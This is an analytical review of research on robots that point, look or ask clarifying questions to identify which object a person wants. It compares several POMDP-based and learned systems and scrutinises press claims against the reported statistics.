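The university's press release said that asking selectively was "significantly better in terms of accuracy and speed" than both alternatives. The paper supports half of this claim, since FETCH-POMDP was significantly more accurate than never asking and significantly faster than fixed asking. It was not significantly faster than never asking, and the paper reports no significant result for accuracy against fixed asking. *Remote Object Fetching with Descriptive Question Asking* (Brennan, 2019), a later undergraduate thesis that Tellex supervised, is more accurate than the press release, stating that the model was not more accurate than always asking in the ambiguous layout.

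Much of the coverage repeated one sentence from the abstract. Digital Trends' *Social robots taught to ask for clarification when confused about a command* said that asking made the robot 25% faster and 2.1% more accurate than "a state-of-the-art baseline". That baseline was a robot that always asked, though readers could easily assume it was one that didn't ask. The 25% therefore measures the benefit of asking less. The 2.1-point gain is about six trials out of 288. The Brown Daily Herald's accuracies for the two layouts, 88.4% and 97.9%, are averages over all three behaviours, including the one that never asked.

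Tellex told Digital Trends that a robot with 90% accuracy fails in one interaction out of ten, and so fails every day if someone uses it daily. She said that with questions, "a failure isn't the end of the story", because the robot can detect the failure and recover. FETCH-POMDP asks questions only before it picks, so it can prevent some errors but can't recover from a wrong pick. If it confidently picks the wrong spoon, the trial ends. In the ambiguous layout, it was still wrong in about one in 15 trials, compared with one in six for the silent robot.

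### The 2020 study: questions through a headset

A pointing question is slow because the robot has to move its arm. Rosen and colleagues used a model called the Physio-Virtual Deixis POMDP, or PVD-POMDP ("deixis" means indicating an object), to look for faster ways to ask. The robot could ask about an object by pointing at it, turning its face towards it, or highlighting it with a virtual sphere that a mixed-reality headset overlaid on the person's view of the room. The rewards penalized pointing the most and highlighting the least.

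The robot can look at an object more quickly than it can point at it, but a look is harder to interpret. The model assumes that people can always tell whether the robot is looking left or right but may confuse objects on the same side. The planner therefore tends to look at isolated objects and point at crowded ones. Highlighting an object with a sphere avoids this tradeoff, because the model treats the sphere as equally clear as a pointing arm.

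The headset also tracked the person's eyes, and the robot used their gaze as evidence of which object they wanted. The model assumes that gaze has a spread of 0.02 radians, so at a distance of 2 m, a single glance aimed exactly at one of two markers 10 cm apart would favour that marker by about 23 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 for a pointing gesture. People tend to look at whatever the robot has just asked about, whether or not they want it, so the robot ignored their gaze for one second after each question.

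The researchers randomly assigned 80 people to a robot that asked no questions, one that asked by pointing or looking, or one that asked through the headset. Everyone wore the headset, because all three robots used gaze. The table held three identical red markers, two identical glasses and a rubber duck. Each person made 18 requests, and a trial counted as wrong if the robot hadn't chosen an object after 30 seconds.

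| | No questions | Pointing or looking | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| Mean time | 7.59 s | 8.10 s | 5.07 s |
| Usability (0–100) | 65.7 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| Trust (0–7) | 4.45 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 29.9 | 24.1 | 19.0 |

The statistics are sounder than in 2017 because the analysis uses one average per person. The two robots that asked questions, taken together, were significantly more accurate than the silent one (p < 0.001) but not significantly faster (p = 0.14). The headset robot was both more accurate (p = 0.02) and faster (p < 0.001) than the one that pointed or looked.

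Rosen and colleagues didn't test pointing and looking separately against silence. Based on the published averages and spreads, that ten-point difference in accuracy is near the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those questions made the average trial half a second longer. The study's clearest evidence is therefore for the headset.

The abstract describes the headset's advantage over physical questions as "a speedup of 160%". The average time was 8.10 seconds with physical questions and 5.07 seconds with the headset, about 37% less. The 160% seems to come from dividing the first time by the second, which gives 1.6 and means the robot was 60% faster. A speedup of 160% in the ordinary sense would have cut the time to about 3.1 seconds.

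Rosen and colleagues find it remarkable that the headset robot was both the fastest and the most accurate, since speed usually comes at the expense of accuracy. Quicker questions can improve both, because the robot can check more of its guesses and still finish early. The paper doesn't separate this effect from other possible causes, such as people misreading where the robot was looking or slow physical questions running into the 30-second limit.

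People also rated the robots that asked questions as more usable (p = 0.02), more trustworthy (p < 0.01) and less work to use (p = 0.01) than the silent one. The headset robot had the best average ratings, but none of its leads over the physical robot was statistically significant. *POMDPS and Mixed Reality for Resolving References to Objects*, a summary on the Humans to Robots Lab's website, nevertheless says that the headset robot outperformed both others on these ratings.

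The silent robot's low accuracy suggests that real gaze and gestures were much noisier than the model assumed, although some of its failures may have been trials that ran out of time. Such noise makes questions more useful, and it may also make it harder for a robot to judge when to ask one. The 2020 study can't show how well the robot judged this, because it had no robot that always asked. Of these two studies, only the 2017 one, with 16 people, directly compared selective and constant asking.

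## Later models with richer questions and wider searches

FETCH-POMDP can ask only "this one?", and only about objects on a predefined list. Later systems let robots ask about an object's appearance or position, which can rule out several candidates at once. They also let robots recognise unlisted objects and look for objects that are out of sight. LEGS-POMDP, a 2026 system from Tellex's lab, searches an area much larger than a table but can't ask questions.

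### Questions that describe the object

In *INGRESS*, Shridhar, Mittal and Hsu (2019) criticised the fixed question and replaced it with questions built from descriptions that neural networks generate. One network describes an object by its own features, such as "the blue cup", and another by its position, such as "the cup on the left". The planner, INGRESS-POMDP, selects a description, and the robot asks, for example, "do you mean the blue cup?" The networks learned from large collections of captioned photographs, so the robot doesn't need a word list for each object.

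A plain "yes" or "no" counts as 99-to-1 evidence, as in FETCH-POMDP. If the person adds a description, the robot also multiplies each object's probability by the chance that the network would describe it in those words. In one example, a person asks for "that cup" when there are three blue cups and two red ones. The robot asks about a blue cup, and the person says "no, the red one". The robot asks about the red cup on the left, hears "no, the other one", and picks the red cup on the right. It doesn't take "the red one" to mean a red apple, because its belief still reflects the earlier word "cup".

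Shridhar and colleagues deduct only 1 point for a spoken question, which needs no arm movement. The robot gains 10 points for the right object and loses 10 for the wrong one. The calculation that gave FETCH-POMDP a threshold of 0.72 gives 0.94 here, so when two objects are possible, this robot should ask whenever its confidence in the likelier one is below 0.94.

In a study with 24 people, INGRESS-POMDP asked an average of 1.45 questions per request, compared with 2.75 for a robot that pointed at each candidate in turn. The test favoured descriptions, however, because experimenters told people to choose a different object from the one the robot first asked about, and people using the pointing robot could answer only yes or no. Some of the gain therefore comes from letting INGRESS-POMDP's users reply with a description, such as "no, the red cup".

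Participants often copied the robot's phrasing, and a few said they wouldn't have used terms like "top left" if the robot hadn't. This is some evidence for the assumption in Wu's model that a robot's statements change what people say next, though people may have been imitating the robot without considering what it believed.

Allowing any reply makes planning harder, because the robot has to anticipate what people might say. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* addresses this with Attr-POMDP, a model whose questions list the possible answers, as in "what is the color of your target, red or yellow?" The robot can also ask about location, or point to one object and ask about it. After an answer, the robot multiplies each object's probability by the chance that the object has the stated property. If its colour classifier gives a pear a 90% chance of being green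 and an apple a 5% chance, the answer "green" favours the pear by 18 to 1.

The researchers compared the planners in 70 trials on a real robot, with eight to ten objects on the table:

| Planner | Correct object | Questions per trial |
|---|---|---|
| FETCH-POMDP | 57 of 70 (81%) | 3.20 |
| INGRESS-POMDP | 60 of 70 (86%) | 2.69 |
| Attr-POMDP | 64 of 70 (91%) | 2.03 |

The reduction in questions is clearer than the gain in accuracy over FETCH-POMDP, which was seven trials. The requests came only in words, so FETCH-POMDP could not use pointing, which had been its main way of telling identical objects apart. The researchers also wrote the requests to be ambiguous.

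In 2019, Brennan added questions such as "is it blue?" to FETCH-POMDP and tried them with three people who could see the table. The new version was slower for two of them, and Brennan noticed that people usually gave enough detail without being asked. He then tested the questions through a web page, where people couldn't see which bowls the robot was choosing between. The robot retrieved the right bowl in 36 of 45 attempts, and many of the failures were timing errors in which it took the answer to one question as the answer to the next.

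### Objects hidden in clutter

FETCH-POMDP cannot infer that the wanted object is missing from its list. *INVIGORATE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave each detected object its own probability of being the target. If all these probabilities are low, the robot can remove objects to look underneath.

INVIGORATE uses neural networks to detect objects, match them to the request and estimate which ones block others. The researchers measured how the matching scores differ between right and wrong objects, and the robot uses those measurements as an observation model. The robot therefore treats a network's output as noisy evidence that further views can correct. Its questions describe an object by its neighbours, such as "do you mean the apple on the right of the cup?", because clutter often hides an object's own features. A "yes" makes that object the only target, while a "no" rules it out and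 barely changes the other objects' probabilities.

In 100 test cases, INVIGORATE retrieved the right object 83% of the time, compared with 68% for a system that followed the networks' top predictions. It asked only 0.65 questions per case on average, and its success rate fell by about 17 points when it couldn't ask any. An experimenter removed objects by hand when a grasp failed, so these figures measure the robot's decisions more than its ability to grasp objects.

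A robot that asks questions only when it is uncertain can still take the wrong object. In one failure, a person asked for "remote", meaning a partly hidden black remote control. The matching network gave the black remote a very low score, so the robot took a white one without asking. Zhang and colleagues suggest calibrating the networks, which means adjusting their scores to match how often they are right.

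### LEGS-POMDP: searching a larger space

In LEGS-POMDP, He and colleagues extend the search beyond a table. The robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, knows its own position and has a map of the obstacles, but it doesn't know where the target is. It can move forwards or backwards, turn, look for more evidence, or declare that it has found the target, which ends the search. A correct declaration earns a reward, and every move or look incurs a small penalty.

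The observation model combines vision, gesture and language:

log Z(o | s) = w_v log P_v(o_v | s) + w_g log P_g(o_g | s) + w_l log P_l(o_l | s)

Each P is the likelihood of one kind of evidence if the target is at location s, and each w sets how much that evidence counts. With all three weights at 1, the formula simply multiplies the likelihoods. With a weight of 0.5, a gesture that favours one location by 9 to 1 counts as only 3 to 1. Lower weights can limit the effect of an unreliable sensor or of counting related evidence twice.

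The language term depends on how well an object matches the description, and it has a minimum value so that a poor match never rules out an object. On the real robot, one program divides the camera image into regions, and the language model GPT-4o chooses the region that matches the description. In a test on photographs, this method identified the right object 91.4% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a standard object detector.

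In The Brown Daily Herald's *How understanding human-dog interaction can help make better robots*, Tellex said the robot could search for "an open-ended object based on arbitrary language and gesture", whereas earlier approaches used a pre-defined set. FETCH-POMDP did use such a set, but INGRESS and INVIGORATE had already dropped fixed object categories.

### What the dogs contributed

Tellex also said that dogs can follow human pointing, "and we wanted our robots to do it too". *Find It Like a Dog*, by He, Pelgrim and colleagues, describes a study of this ability in which six dog owners hid treats under one of four cups and pointed to the right one. Over 72 trials, the dogs went to the correct cup first 37% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They chose the correct side 76% of the time but tended to prefer the cup nearer their owner.

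The researchers compared five lines through a person's body to find which best shows where the person is pointing. Lines to the wrist from the eye, nose or shoulder passed within about 0.5 to 0.6 m of the target on average. A line based only on the direction of the face missed by 2.7 m, perhaps because people looked at the target first and then back at the dog as they raised their arm. All five lines identified the cup more accurately than the dogs did, so the robot had little to gain from copying how dogs choose. The study's practical contribution was data on unscripted pointing.

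LEGS-POMDP averages the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist, and treats the result as the centre of a cone. The cone is wider when the three lines disagree. On a public dataset of people pointing at objects, its centre missed the target direction by an average of 14.4 degrees, compared with 17.0 for the shoulder line, the best single line. At a distance of 2 m, 14.4 degrees amounts to an error of about half a metre, so a robot often needs words as well.

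### When the instruction is wrong

He and colleagues tested the whole system in simulated grids of up to 20 by 20 cells:

| Input from the person | Success | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Language and gesture | 88.8% | 76.8 |
| Language only | 71.0% | 95.8 |
| Gesture only | 61.8% | 122.5 |
| None | 48.2% | 162.3 |
| Wrong gesture | 17.0% | 91.2 |
| Wrong language | 9.3% | 95.9 |
| Conflicting language and gesture | 2.4% | 59.0 |

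Correct words and gestures complement each other, but a wrong instruction is much worse than none. With no instruction, the robot searches for a long time and succeeds about half the time, whereas with conflicting instructions it takes the fewest steps and almost always fails. A robot that weighed one correct cue against one wrong one should do better, so the result may depend on how the simulation created the conflict.

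In LEGS-POMDP, the robot can look again but can't ask a clarifying question. Looking again doesn't help if the person named the wrong object or the software misheard them, and it may make things worse if the robot treats the same wrong gesture as new evidence each time.

Adding FETCH-POMDP's "this one?" would help most when words and gestures conflict. If words favour one object by 9 to 1 and a gesture favours another just as strongly, the robot's belief is evenly split and a question is well worth asking. A single wrong instruction is harder to catch, because the robot can be confident and wrong. FETCH-POMDP has the same weakness, since two mistaken words can make it too confident to ask. To catch such mistakes, a robot would need to allow for the chance that the whole instruction is wrong, or confirm its choice when an error would be serious.

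There is much less evidence from the real robot. In one test, Spot stayed in place and made ten observations of a scene with five objects, including three identical red cups. Using language and gesture together reduced the entropy of its belief by 60.8%, compared with 40.6% for gesture and 34.2% for language. Entropy also falls when a robot becomes sure of the wrong cup, so this doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers also demonstrated a successful search but report no success rate for the physical robot. Brown University's *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects?* attributes the success rate of nearly 90% to lab experiments with a four-legged robot, but in the research paper that figure comes from simulation.

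### MIGU: one question, then act

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) revisits FETCH-POMDP's choice between acting and asking, using newer perception methods. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, proposes candidate objects and gives each a confidence score. The robot multiplies each score by the likelihood of the pointing gesture, which it calculates in three dimensions from the person's eye and index finger.

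The robot then considers yes-or-no questions about colour, size, shape or position, leaving out anything the person has already mentioned. The value of acting is the probability of the most likely object times the reward for success. If the best question would raise that value by more than the penalty for asking, the robot asks it. In one run, the two leading bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. After dropping the unlikely candidates and rescaling the remaining probabilities, the robot had about a 57% chance of being right if it acted at once. A correct answer would raise that to 100%, so it asked a question.

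On 100 real scenes, MIGU identified the target 83% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% without the vision-language model's scores, to 46% without pointing, and to 58% when Lu and colleagues replaced their pointing model with the broad bell curve from Whitney and colleagues' 2016 filter. MIGU's probabilities were also closer to the truth than those from LEGS-POMDP, whose pointing model works mainly in two dimensions. This matters because the robot uses the probabilities, as well as its best guess, to decide whether to ask a question.

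The evidence that asking questions helps is weaker. Clarification raised the planning success rate from 83.3% to 91.7%, but that is a rise from 20 successes to 22 in 24 trials (eight tasks, each repeated three times).

Because MIGU allows only one question, its formula makes the robot less likely to ask as the number of lookalikes grows, even though several questions in a row could identify the object. The best yes-or-no question raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% with two equally likely objects, but only from 12.5% to 25% with eight. MIGU also gives a wrong object a value of zero, the same as achieving nothing, so it can't represent harmful mistakes.

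### Setting the threshold by calibration

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) takes another approach, in which the user first chooses how often the robot may be wrong. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. Suppose the user accepts a 10% error rate and, in 90% of test cases with known answers, the model gave the right option a score of at least 0.2. If the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2, its set should contain the right one about 90% of the time in similar situations.

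The robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, and a vision-language model compares them with the instruction. If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements, because knowing what they want wouldn't give it a skill it lacks. In ambiguous situations, this approach performed 30% better than earlier methods that used the model's scores without calibrating them.

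With this method, the robot asks for help whenever the set contains more than one option, so larger sets mean more interruptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model behind a robot planner to produce smaller sets, so the robot asks for help less often at the same target success rate.

A conformal threshold doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be. With the 0.2 cut-off, a robot that gives two bottles scores of 0.85 and 0.15 will pick the first, whether they contain shampoo or medicine. Derner (2026) makes this objection in *CATWAY* and adds that the guarantee doesn't carry over to a new kind of environment. His program calibrates a language model's probabilities and then applies a table of penalties, much as FETCH-POMDP does with its rewards. The penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking an unnecessary question and 20 for executing an unsafe instruction.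 The robot should therefore act only if it is at least 83% sure that an instruction is clear rather than ambiguous, and about 95% sure that it is clear rather than unsafe.

Derner set up the program on household instructions and then tested it unchanged on other robot tasks. In the two new settings he created, it performed significantly better than simpler methods in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly worse. The tests used written instructions and did not involve a moving robot. Each decision took eleven runs of a language model, compared with one for a direct prompt. Lu and colleagues left calibration out of MIGU because it would have needed a huge dataset.

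### Explicit beliefs or one large model

He and colleagues argue for keeping the belief explicit instead of training one end-to-end model to turn images and instructions directly into movements. Engineers can inspect an explicit belief, replace the gesture or language module separately, and move the system to another robot without retraining. Training an end-to-end model would also require large datasets of natural pointing, which are hard to collect. They add that such a model would fall short in large, ambiguous environments because it couldn't search systematically, but they didn't test one.

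Some recent findings support their concern about uncertainty. *CLARA* (2026) found that large vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless someone guides them to ask. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) attributes these models' trouble with pointing partly to a shortage of gestures in their training data.

End-to-end models are learning to interpret pointing and gaze and to ask about unclear instructions. *GIVE* (2026) draws a line from the person's index finger onto the camera image, then passes the image to a model that controls the robot. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a person's gaze to distinguish between similar objects. The data shortage is also easing, as *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026) supplies more than 10,000 simulated examples. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) shows that a learned system can detect an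 ambiguous instruction, ask about it in conversation and then produce the movements itself. A robot can therefore ask questions without a hand-built belief state.

The two approaches also overlap. LEGS-POMDP and MIGU both use large models to interpret words but calculate pointing and planning separately. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues go further and use a language model to generate possibilities for what the user might want, so their program can keep an explicit belief without a list of them written in advance. They warn that a language model's own probabilities can shift with irrelevant details such as typos.

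A robot that detects ambiguity must still decide whether a question is worth asking. With an explicit belief, a designer can double the penalty for a wrong object and calculate the new threshold for asking without retraining. Derner tested the alternative of stating the penalties in a prompt, using three small language models and household instructions. In every comparison, his program's decisions incurred significantly lower penalties than those made with the prompt. Larger models may follow stated penalties more closely.
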